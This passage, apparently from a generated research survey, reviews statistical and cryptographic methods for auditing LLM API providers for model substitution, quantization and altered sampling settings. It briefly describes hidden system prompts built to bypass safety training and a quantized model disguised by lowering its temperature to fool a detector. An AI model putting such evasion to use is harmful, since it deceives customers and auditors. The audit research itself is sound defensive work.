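Cai and colleagues found that text classifiers could not detect quantization. They trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish a model's outputs from those of its 8-bit version, using 10,000 texts from each. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same kind of classifier had distinguished different models about 98% of the time.

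Asking the model to identify itself worked no better. The answers usually included only the model's family and developer. Direct questions about size or quantization produced reliable answers less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling another model to call itself LLaMA usually changed its answer.

Benchmark scores were too similar to distinguish Llama-3-70B from its 8-bit version. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, they scored 78.2% and 77.8% respectively. Hidden settings make such comparisons harder because accuracy can fall at high temperatures. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature could blame a poor score on the setting when the cause is a weaker model.

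The two-sample test of Gao and colleagues could detect 8-bit versions of Llama's 70B models when they answered every request. When they answered only 20% of requests, power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. The mathematics explains most of this loss. If a provider sends a fraction ρ of requests to a substitute, the response distribution is

F = (1 − ρ) F_M + ρ F_S,

where F_M and F_S are the distributions of the advertised model and the substitute. The difference F − F_M equals ρ(F_S − F_M), so the maximum mean discrepancy shrinks by a factor of ρ and its square by ρ². At 20% substitution, only 4% of the squared distance remains.

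Token log-probabilities gave the strongest evidence, but they vary slightly with software and hardware, even for the same model. The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model, and the provider can stop returning log-probabilities. Four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 returned none. Exact matching under greedy decoding failed because, across 100 prompts, no provider's output matched what the same model produced on the researchers' own machines.

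### Ranking each answer against the reference

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The prompts can be ordinary user requests, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise audits and answer them with the genuine model. The auditor needs the genuine model's weights and generates m = 100 reference answers to each prompt.

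The test scores each answer by how unusual its tokens are. At every step, the reference model ranks the vocabulary from the most to the least likely token. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer, so an answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero. The test then finds where the service's answer falls among the reference answers to the same prompt. If its score is s_i and the reference scores are s_i1, ..., s_im, its percentile is

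r_i = (1/m) × (number of s_ij below s_i + U_i × number of s_ij equal to s_i),

where U_i is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

If the service and the reference have the same response distribution, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from this. With n prompts and the percentiles sorted in increasing order, its statistic is

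ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))².

In the toy vocabulary at T = 1, "red" covers the percentiles from 0 to .665, "blue" those from .665 to .910, and "green" the rest. A service at T = 0.5 returns "red" 87% of the time, so 87% of its percentiles fall in the bottom 66.5% of the range. The test would flag both this service and the substitute with doubled logits for the same reason.

The experiments used 100 prompts and answers of up to 30 tokens, and averaged the power over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%, so a useless test would score about .05. Against 4-bit quantization, the rank test scored .39 for Gemma-2-9B-it, .59 for Mistral-7B and .64 for Llama-3.2-3B. The two-sample test scored .21, .50 and .63 with the same number of API answers. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantization; they scored between .04 and .16. Hidden system prompts designed to bypass safety training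 were much easier to detect, and the rank test scored .86 to .90 on them.

The rank test ignores some differences that mislead the two-sample test, which compares text character by character. Hugging Face's API omitted the space at the start of Mistral's answers, and the two-sample test flagged the API every time. Restoring the space lowered that test's flag rate to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

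The test is sensitive to decoding settings, as the earlier case study on temperature and top-p showed for Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems from MATH and real conversations from WildChat. The paper treats this sensitivity as a merit, because a customer who sets the temperature would want to know if the provider ignored it. That makes sense when the contract specifies the settings, but otherwise the sensitivity produces false alarms about model substitution.

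### Fitting the temperature before looking for outliers

*API-TAIL* treats unknown settings as part of the null hypothesis. Its main idea is that a setting changes all the answers in a batch, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that look strange at any temperature. The test therefore fits one temperature to the whole batch and then counts the answers that still look strange.

The auditor runs the advertised model on the returned text. At each token, this gives the surprisal s_t, its expected value H_t (the entropy) and its variance σ_t², all at temperature T. For an answer of L tokens,

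S(T) = Σ (s_t − H_t), V(T) = Σ σ_t², z(T) = S(T) / √V(T),

with both sums running over the L tokens. The score z says how many standard deviations more surprising the answer is than a typical answer from the advertised model.

The fitted temperature is the one that brings the total of the scores closest to zero:

T̂ = arg min |Σ_r z_r(T)|,

where r runs over the answers and T over a grid from 0.30 to 1.80. The maximum-likelihood estimate would instead balance the totals S_r, which gives more weight to answers with a larger variance. The test then counts the outliers,

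K = number of answers with z_r(T̂) > 3,

and flags the service if K exceeds a threshold τ. To set τ, the auditor simulates honest audits under each configuration in C, finds the 95th percentile of K for each one, and takes the largest.

An idealised example shows why this works. Suppose 180 of 200 answers come from the advertised model, with scores that follow a standard normal distribution, and 20 come from a substitute whose scores average 4 with the same spread. The overall average is 0.4, so fitting the temperature lowers every score by about 0.4. The substitute's scores now average 3.6, and about 15 of its answers remain above 3, compared with almost none of the advertised model's. With a threshold of 7, the test would nearly always detect the substitution. But if the substitute's scores had averaged 2.5, only four or five answers would remain above 3, and the test would detect the substitution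 about 6% of the time.

The main experiment covered Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, as offered by many providers through OpenRouter. Short requests fixed the temperature at 0.5 and allowed 30 tokens, while long requests used each provider's default settings and allowed 400. The set C contained 16 to 19 configurations, including various temperatures, truncation rules, penalties and precisions, and usually a default system prompt. The table gives results for audits of 200 answers. For each model, the false-alarm rate is the highest among the endpoints that the researchers considered honest (17 for Qwen and 9 for Gemma). Power is measured against one closely related substitute per model, which is the previous release for Qwen and a smaller model for Gemma.

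| Audit | Highest false-alarm rate | Power, 5% substituted | Power, 10% | Power, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | .035 | .09 | .33 | .73 |
| Qwen, long | .002 | .19 | .69 | .98 |
| Gemma, short | .003 | .29 | .89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, long | .069 | .95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Doubling the number of answers to 400 raised the power to detect 10% substitution from .33 to .62 for short Qwen answers and from .69 to .93 for long ones. Other substitutes were mostly easier to detect, and the median power over all 16 combinations of substitute and audit was .99 at 10% substitution with 200 answers. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

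Neither the rank test nor the two-sample test, when adapted to the same composite null, detected any 10% substitution in the short audits. The two-sample test was at somewhat of a disadvantage because it had only two API answers per prompt instead of its usual ten. However, in a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt, it still had no power, even at 25% substitution. Both older tests were designed for known settings, and these results don't rule out their use there. When the settings are unknown, raising the tests' thresholds until every legitimate temperature passes leaves almost nothing for them to detect.

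Most of the gain in power came from fitting the temperature. With T fixed at 1, the power of *API-TAIL* against 10% substitution fell to zero in three of the four audits. The fitting method also mattered. For long Qwen answers, the maximum-likelihood temperature was almost the same as T̂, but it left more outliers under some honest configurations, so the threshold rose from 5 to 10 and power dropped by .63.

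The false-alarm rates depend on what the auditor includes in C. Qwen's developer appears to apply a presence penalty, which discourages the model from repeating tokens. When the researchers removed all five penalty configurations from C, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27% of short audits. The test also flagged a provider that said it added its own system prompt, in 79% of short audits and 99% of long ones. The researchers excluded this provider's endpoint from the 17 in the table, so the table's false-alarm rates apply to services with fairly ordinary settings. An unfamiliar system prompt can still look like a different model.

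The test's power also depends on the substitute's settings. With long answers, the test detected 10% substitution by the previous Qwen release in 69% of audits when one provider served the substitute, but almost never when the developer's own platform did. Even with 400 answers and 25% substitution, it detected the developer's version in only 7% of audits. The two versions have the same name, so the difference presumably comes from how the platforms serve them.

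The experiments also stopped at 25% substitution, and the method may miss substitution at higher rates. In the idealised example, if all 200 answers came from the substitute, fitting the temperature would bring their average score back to zero and leave almost no outliers. Real scores would not shift so neatly, but an auditor who suspects full substitution should use another test as well. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) similarly uses two measures in its own audit method, the average score to detect full substitution and a count of telltale answers to detect partial substitution.

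### Where a map of response distributions would fit

The joint Euclidean mirror's fitted surface suits a composite null because it represents the advertised model at many settings. A service's distance from that surface is therefore a version of the minimum distance that Acharyya, Priebe and Helm propose.

No published study appears to have used an embedding of response distributions to detect substitution under unknown settings. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues list possible uses for the data kernel perspective space, such as predicting a model's training data, safety and benchmark scores, but they don't mention substitution. The closest precedent is probably in the appendix to Gao and colleagues' study. They calculated the distance between every pair of providers and quantized versions of a model, then plotted them in two dimensions using spectral clustering, a method related to multidimensional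 scaling. The providers that passed the audit usually appeared near the full-precision and 16-bit references. But all the samples nominally used temperature 1, so it's unclear from the plots whether an honest service at another temperature would have appeared among the dishonest ones.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) did allow for unknown settings, using a trained classifier instead of a map of distances. The classifier uses an application's answers to eight questions to identify which of 42 model versions the application runs. Its accuracy exceeded 95% under various system prompts and sampling settings, which is evidence that some differences between models persist when the settings change. A second version of the tool learns a vector for each model's behaviour, so auditors can add new models later. However, the main classifier always chooses one of the models it was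 trained on, and its rate of false accusations is not controlled.

Pasquini and colleagues look for questions whose answers differ between models but stay similar when the settings change. An auditor trying to recover a temperature needs questions whose answers change with the temperature, so a set that works well for one task may work poorly for the other.

A map would probably work best against full substitution by a clearly different model. Under partial substitution, the mean discrepancy and the Wasserstein distance W1 both shrink in proportion to ρ, as the maximum mean discrepancy does. When a test compares average answers, the sampling error in the squared distance shrinks only as one over the number of answers, so detecting 10% substitution takes roughly 100 times as many answers as detecting full substitution. *API-TAIL* avoids this problem by examining answers one at a time. A map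 may also miss quantization. One of Cai and colleagues' classifiers was built on text embeddings, and it did no better than the others at telling 8-bit versions from the originals.

The rank test and *API-TAIL* require the model's weights, but a map and the relay test don't. The relay test needs only a trusted endpoint, but it compares the service with a single reference configuration. An auditor could extend it by storing reference answers at many settings, if the trusted endpoint allows those settings to be changed. For the four models that Miao and colleagues priced, one set of 5,000 reference answers cost between 6 and 96 cents, so 20 settings would cost less than $20 per model. Because the answers come from short lists, the auditor could estimate each distribution by counting answers, without a text embedding.

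Researchers could test whether an embedding adds anything by building a grid of samples from one open model at many temperatures, truncation rules and system prompts. They could then embed new samples, some from the same model at settings missing from the grid and others from different models. The first group would be used to measure the false-alarm rate and the second to measure power. Running *API-TAIL* and the extended relay test on the same samples would show which method works best with unfamiliar settings.

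## Audits of live services, and what each kind of access allows

In an experiment, researchers set up the services themselves, so they know which ones run as advertised. An auditor who flags a live service rarely learns why its outputs differed from those expected. The faults in Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 are an exception, because the company later explained them.

### Faults and policies that providers have documented

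InfoQ (2025) lists three overlapping bugs that Anthropic reported. A routing error related to the context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. A misconfiguration on some servers corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and of Sonnet 4 until September 2. A compiler bug in the top-k calculation affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), engineers found on September 12 that one of the bugs had also affected Opus 3, and they closed the incident on September 17.

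*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a top-k sampling bug stopped Anthropic's servers from choosing the most likely tokens, and that some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic hadn't done this on purpose, and Willison (2025) quotes its statement that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. But the response distribution had still changed, and from outside, the top-k bug could easily have looked like a new truncation rule.

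The fault would also have been hard to detect. It affected at most 16% of requests, so the squared maximum mean discrepancy would have been at most 0.16², or 2.6%, of its value if every request had been affected.

A difference between the requested and measured temperature can also be official policy. DeepSeek's published conversion for its V3 API turns a requested temperature of 1.0 into 0.3, so an auditor who requests 1.0 should measure 0.3.

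### Watching inputs where two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for detecting changes to a service with few tokens. It sends border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest logit. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then outputs one of those tokens almost every time.

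With two possible tokens, let p be the probability of the first. If a change to the model shifts the gap between their logits by a small amount δ, the information about that shift in a single answer is roughly

p(1 − p) δ² / T².

When two tokens are tied, p is ½, so the information in each answer, p(1 − p)/T², grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token leads by Δ, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ/T), much faster than 1/T² grows, so the answers contain almost no information. For tied tokens, a shift of .01 raises the first token's share from 50% to 50.25% at T = 1, but to 99.995% at T = .001.

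Rounding and run-to-run noise make ties for the most likely token common in practice, though exact ties should almost never occur in theory. Chauvin and colleagues searched for prompts that produce such ties, called border inputs, by sending one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produced more than one answer. They searched 131 endpoints at 34 providers and found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints.

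B3IT was first tested on nine open models altered by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise to the weights. Accuracy was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. B3IT reached an AUC of .90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature 0, reached .61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach .88. B3IT could often detect even a single step of fine-tuning, with an AUC of .87.

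The live monitoring was smaller than the search, covering 53 endpoints from an earlier list of 93. Each day for 23 days, it sent every endpoint five prompts and collected three new answers to each. With only three answers, an unchanged border input that gives two tokens equally often will produce the same token all three times in a quarter of cases, which looks the same as if one token had taken over. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged the distances over the prompts and counted a change only if the average stayed below .5 for at least four days and then above .5 for at least four more.

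The study found eight changes, on 15% of the endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one, in which Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Two more, both involving DeepSeek-V3 at other providers, may be related to a similar redirection. The other five have no known cause, so the false-alarm rate on live services can't be calculated from these results. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

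A flag could mean a new model, a new system prompt, lower precision or different hardware. The method would not detect a change to the default temperature, because each request overrides the default with 0.

### Identifying a model from one-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models for one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a smell", with eight answers to each. Most models give similar answers, but each also has unusual favourites that it repeats. To identify an unknown service, the method adds up a score for each candidate model m over all the service's answers:

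Σ log [ (n_m(c, a) + 0.1) / (N_m(c) + 0.1 V_c) ].

Here n_m(c, a) is how often model m gave answer a to question c, N_m(c) is its total number of answers to that question, and V_c is the number of distinct answers to it from all the models, plus one. Suppose one model answered "petrichor" six times out of eight, another never did in eight answers, and V_c is 20. The fractions are 6.1/10 and 0.1/10, so a single "petrichor" from the service is 61 times as likely under the first model as under the second.

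With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method picked the right model 92.5% of the time. In a blind test on another host, DeepInfra, it identified all ten models using two answers to nearly every question, and eight of the ten using only the best 20 questions. Because the test covered only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the perfect score is wide, from 69% to 100%.

Parikh then audited 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. The whole audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20, or about 7 cents per endpoint. Ninety-two endpoints matched the model they claimed to serve. The other four had different explanations:

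| Claimed model | Closest match | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | A different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | The claimed model with reasoning switched off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | Unresolved |

The evidence for the Maverick substitution is strong because it includes billed token counts as well as the answers. For three test messages, the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens. These match Gemma 4's counts exactly, whereas Maverick's tokenizer gives 15, 40 and 21. Two of three replies also identified the model as Gemma 4. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release of Maverick but didn't address the token counts, and the endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter.

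A second test compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model and flagged 22 of the 96. Eighteen of those still matched the claimed model, so most flags probably reflect differences in configuration. For example, 11 of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did 38% of the time.

A system prompt also makes identification harder. On 31 questions asked twice, accuracy was 98% without a system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant" and 86% with a made-up persona. Parikh collected all the data at temperature 1, so the effect of a different temperature is unknown. A lower temperature would make a model's most common answers more frequent, which might not change the identification but could easily make the comparison between providers flag a difference.

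A hidden instruction can distort a temperature estimate, and an auditor can sometimes detect one from the number of input tokens billed. Grok 4.7 billed 1,247 input tokens for a one-line question that GPT-4o billed as 12. But five models, including GPT-5.5, gave the current date with no extra tokens billed, so a normal bill doesn't prove that nothing was added. *AgentProv*, a study that Parikh cites, reports that an injected prompt also caused false alarms in other tests. Model Equality Testing rejected genuine models 67% of the time, and the rank-based test rejected them 53% of the time.

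### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Decoding settings matter less if the auditor asks questions that a model answers the same way every time. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for such questions near the limit of what a model knows, such as the boiling point of an obscure compound. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones are inconsistent. For facts between these extremes, a model may repeatedly give an answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models don't share.

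The auditor gets these answers from the developer's official API, or another trusted endpoint, and then asks the questions again to see how often the trusted model's answers change. GPT-5.4's answers changed on 1.6% of 317 questions, or about five. The method takes the upper 99% confidence limit for that rate, about 4.1%, as the highest rate of disagreement an honest relay should show. A relay whose answers differ from the trusted ones on 20 or more of the 317 questions would then fail a binomial test at the 5% level.

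In controlled tests on 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 retests of the same models, or in 28 retests with a newer set. These 44 results are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

KBF also handled unfamiliar settings well. Fang and colleagues tried six configurations with different system prompts, retrieved documents and temperatures from 0 to 0.7. KBF flagged none of 30 honest services, while Model Equality Testing flagged 29. The exceptions came at more extreme settings, where GPT-4.1-nano failed at temperature 1.0 and Kimi-K2 failed when a system prompt asked for approximate answers.

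This stability limits what KBF can detect. It flagged none of nine quantized deployments, and it would be a poor way to estimate temperature because its questions are chosen to give the same answers at different temperatures.

The references also go out of date. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 official endpoints after six months, GLM-5's rate of disagreement with its earlier answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, so an auditor using the old answers would have accused an honest relay.

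The method flagged 12 of 42 live endpoints on 11 relay platforms, including 10 for Claude models. Some platforms sold the same Claude model at two prices. For Opus 4.6, the cheaper option failed on five of seven platforms and the more expensive option failed on one. This pattern would be expected if relays were substituting cheaper models, but Fang and colleagues say that establishing the causes would take independent evidence.

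| Audit | Services | Flagged | False alarms in controls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3IT | 53 | 8 (15%) | Not measured on live services | $0.52 per endpoint per year |
| One-word answers, identification | 96 | 4 (4%) | 0 of 10 in the blind test | About 7 cents per endpoint |
| One-word answers, comparison between providers | 96 | 22 (23%) | Not measured | Included above |
| KBF | 42 | 12 (29%) | 0 of 44 | Up to $0.67 per audit |

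The KBF cost excludes the $7.07 spent preparing the questions for six models. The flag rates aren't directly comparable because Chauvin and colleagues monitored inexpensive endpoints for changes, Parikh checked open models on a large marketplace, and Fang and colleagues checked relays, which have more to gain from replacing an expensive model.

### Where the reference grid can come from

None of these audits estimates a temperature. An auditor could estimate one with a labelled reference grid, but where the grid can come from depends on the auditor's access.

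With open weights, the auditor can build the grid locally and choose every temperature, truncation rule and system prompt. This makes the labels reliable, but the local software may differ from the provider's. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's library made about as much difference as having vLLM store intermediate results at 8-bit precision. The auditor should therefore include several engines in the grid, or at least measure how much they differ.

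The downloaded model may also be faulty. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from Ollama's official library and found seven that solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. All seven were heavily quantized versions of small models. A quick comparison of the local copy's scores with published ones would catch a failure this severe.

If the model is closed but its API accepts a temperature, the auditor can build the grid only through the service itself. Each label is then the temperature the auditor requested, which may not be the one the service used. If the service ignores the request, all the answers come from the same distribution, and any differences between temperature labels are noise. If it rescales the request, as DeepSeek does, the grid still works in API units but may cover a narrower range of temperatures than the labels suggest. If DeepSeek's conversion is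 proportional, requests from 0.1 to 0.9 correspond to softmax temperatures of only 0.03 to 0.27.

Such a grid is most useful for finding a default temperature. The auditor can send the same prompt without specifying a temperature and see where the answers fall on the grid. The auditor could also use it to check a relay or a chat product against the developer's API. It can't reveal a substitution that happened before the auditor built the grid, because the reference answers would come from the substitute too.

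### The cost of 8,100 answers

Baum and colleagues' grid, for example, has 81 combinations with 100 answers each. If the prompt and the answer are each 50 tokens long, the grid uses 405,000 input tokens and 405,000 output tokens. The table applies the OpenRouter prices that Fang and colleagues recorded in September 2026. It shows only what the tokens would cost, and some of the models listed may not accept a temperature setting.

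| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the grid | With 1,000 reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 / $50.00 | $24.30 | $429.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15.00 | $7.09 | $128.59 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.30 | $5.16 |

Providers usually charge for reasoning as output, so reasoning can easily make up most of the bill. A hidden prefix as long as Grok 4.7's would also add about 10 million input tokens over the grid, which would cost $25 at GPT-5.4's full input price, though cached text is often cheaper.

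At one request per second, the grid would take two and a quarter hours. Each later check needs only 100 answers, which would cost 30 cents on GPT-6 Astra without reasoning. An auditor interested only in temperature could drop the instruction weights and build a grid of nine settings for $2.70.

The number of settings is a bigger problem than the price per answer. Adding nine values of top-p to the full grid would raise it to 729 combinations and 72,900 answers, which would cost $219 on GPT-6 Astra without reasoning. Adding nine values of a repetition penalty as well would raise the cost to nearly $2,000. Using 20 prompts instead of one, with 100 answers to each, would multiply either cost by 20.

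An auditor who runs the grid locally pays for computing time instead. A graphics processor generating 1,000 tokens per second across parallel requests would produce the original 405,000 output tokens in about seven minutes. At that speed, the auditor could include more prompts, truncation rules and engines.

### Closed models with fixed settings

Some closed models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, reject non-default sampling settings, so an auditor can't query them across a grid of settings. The published form of B3IT also won't work on these models, because it needs a temperature at or near zero. The auditor can still save a baseline of answers under the fixed settings and test later answers against it.

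Repeated tests need a strict threshold. With a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly tests of an unchanged service would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A threshold of about 0.1% per test keeps the yearly chance near 5%. The auditor can also confirm each alarm with a fresh sample.

Without labels, the auditor can't estimate the temperature before or after a change, but may be able to estimate the ratio of the new temperature to the old from the frequencies of two one-token answers. If only the temperature changes, the logarithm of the ratio of those frequencies is inversely proportional to T, so dividing the old logarithm by the new one gives T_new / T_old. Suppose a service answers "red" 665 times and "blue" 245 times in 1,000 requests, and later 867 and 117 times in another 1,000. The logarithms are 1.00 and 2.00, so the estimated temperature ratio is 0.50, with a standard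 error of about 0.045.

Distinguishing a temperature change from a different model takes more than one pair of answers. A temperature change should give the same ratio between old and new log-odds for every pair of answers on every prompt, while a new model or system prompt usually won't. This follows from the softmax formula but is not a published test, and it would probably fail for models that reason before answering. Like any test based on sampling, it would also miss a substitute with scaled-up logits.

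### Replaying the provider's random numbers

An auditor with the weights can check individual tokens if the provider also shares its random numbers. Many inference engines draw a token by adding random noise to each logit and choosing the highest total. With noise g_i for token i, the score is

z_i + T g_i.

Adding Gumbel noise to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total gives each token the same probability as sampling from the softmax. A seed number determines the noise, so an auditor who has the seed can calculate which token the advertised model should have chosen. The DiFR method measures how far that token's total exceeds the total the auditor calculates for the token the service returned.

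In the toy vocabulary, suppose the noise is −0.5 for "red", 1.2 for "blue" and 0.3 for "green". At T = 1 the scores are 1.5, 2.2 and 0.3, so a service that really uses T = 1 must answer "blue". At T = 0.5 the scores are 1.75, 1.6 and 0.15, so the service answers "red". An auditor who expects T = 1 and knows the seed would record a difference of 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7, but without the seed would see nothing unusual in the answer "red".

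Rounding differences occasionally change which token is chosen, but in Karvonen and colleagues' tests more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. DiFR distinguished a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens. The researchers also tried to disguise a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B by lowering its temperature until its average log-probability matched the original's. A detector based on that average did little better than chance, but DiFR remained accurate.

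Small temperature changes were sometimes harder to detect. When the honest samples for Qwen3-30B-A3B came from a mixture of hardware, the AUC for a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was only .77 after 10,000 tokens. When the auditor and provider used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. With a shared seed, the auditor could also replay the answers at several temperatures and see which reproduced the most tokens. This would be direct evidence of a changed setting, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test it.

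At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise, so the auditor doesn't need a seed. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues used this to check five providers of Llama 3.1 8B with 2,000 prompts. Groq and Silicon Flow behaved roughly as advertised. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider could pass this check by serving the real model only at temperature 0.

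### Proofs and vendor checks

Outside auditors can't use DiFR on a closed model because they don't have the weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider prove it ran a particular model without revealing the model. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights but keeps them secret. With every answer, it also commits to the logits it used. The auditor sends ordinary requests, waits for the answers, and only then demands proofs for them.

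Each proof shows that the tokens follow from the recorded logits and that the answer and the billed token count match those tokens. It also recalculates the logits with the committed model and reports how far the two sets differ. For LLaMA3-70B at its normal 16-bit precision, the difference exceeded .1 at 0.017% of steps. At 8-bit precision this rose to 1.7%, and with an 8-billion-parameter substitute it was 11%. (The measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.)

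A single proof often misses quantization. With the false-alarm rate held to an estimated one in 100,000, the method detected between 1.3% and 10.3% of 8-bit answers, depending on the model and the questions. But the auditor needs to catch only a few. If the provider cheats on a fraction α of requests and each proof detects cheating with probability d, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection is

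N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − αd).

For α = 10% and d = 1%, this is about 3,000.

Generating a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request, but the provider would generate proofs for only a tiny share of its traffic. Recording the logits slowed the service by at most 1%. Guo and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate from a statistical model of rare events because they had too few honest answers to measure it directly.

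These proofs link particular answers to particular weights, whereas sampling can show only that answers look typical of a model. They can also expose inflated charges for hidden reasoning, which may not be detectable from the text. However, the provider's commitment to a model doesn't show that it is the one advertised. Guo and colleagues tested substitution and quantization, but not changes to decoding settings. To cover temperature, the proof would have to include the declared sampling rule and prevent the provider from choosing convenient random numbers afterwards.

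A developer can also check other companies that serve its model. Moonshot AI publishes a verifier for its Kimi K2 model that compares how different providers' versions call external tools. Karvonen and colleagues report that some providers' results were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference. The verifier compares only samples, so it doesn't reveal why the results differ. But the developer knows the intended template, precision and settings, while outside auditors often have to guess what an honest deployment should look like. The developer of a closed model could also publish labelled answers at many temperatures, which auditors could use as a reference even when the public API doesn't let them set the temperature.
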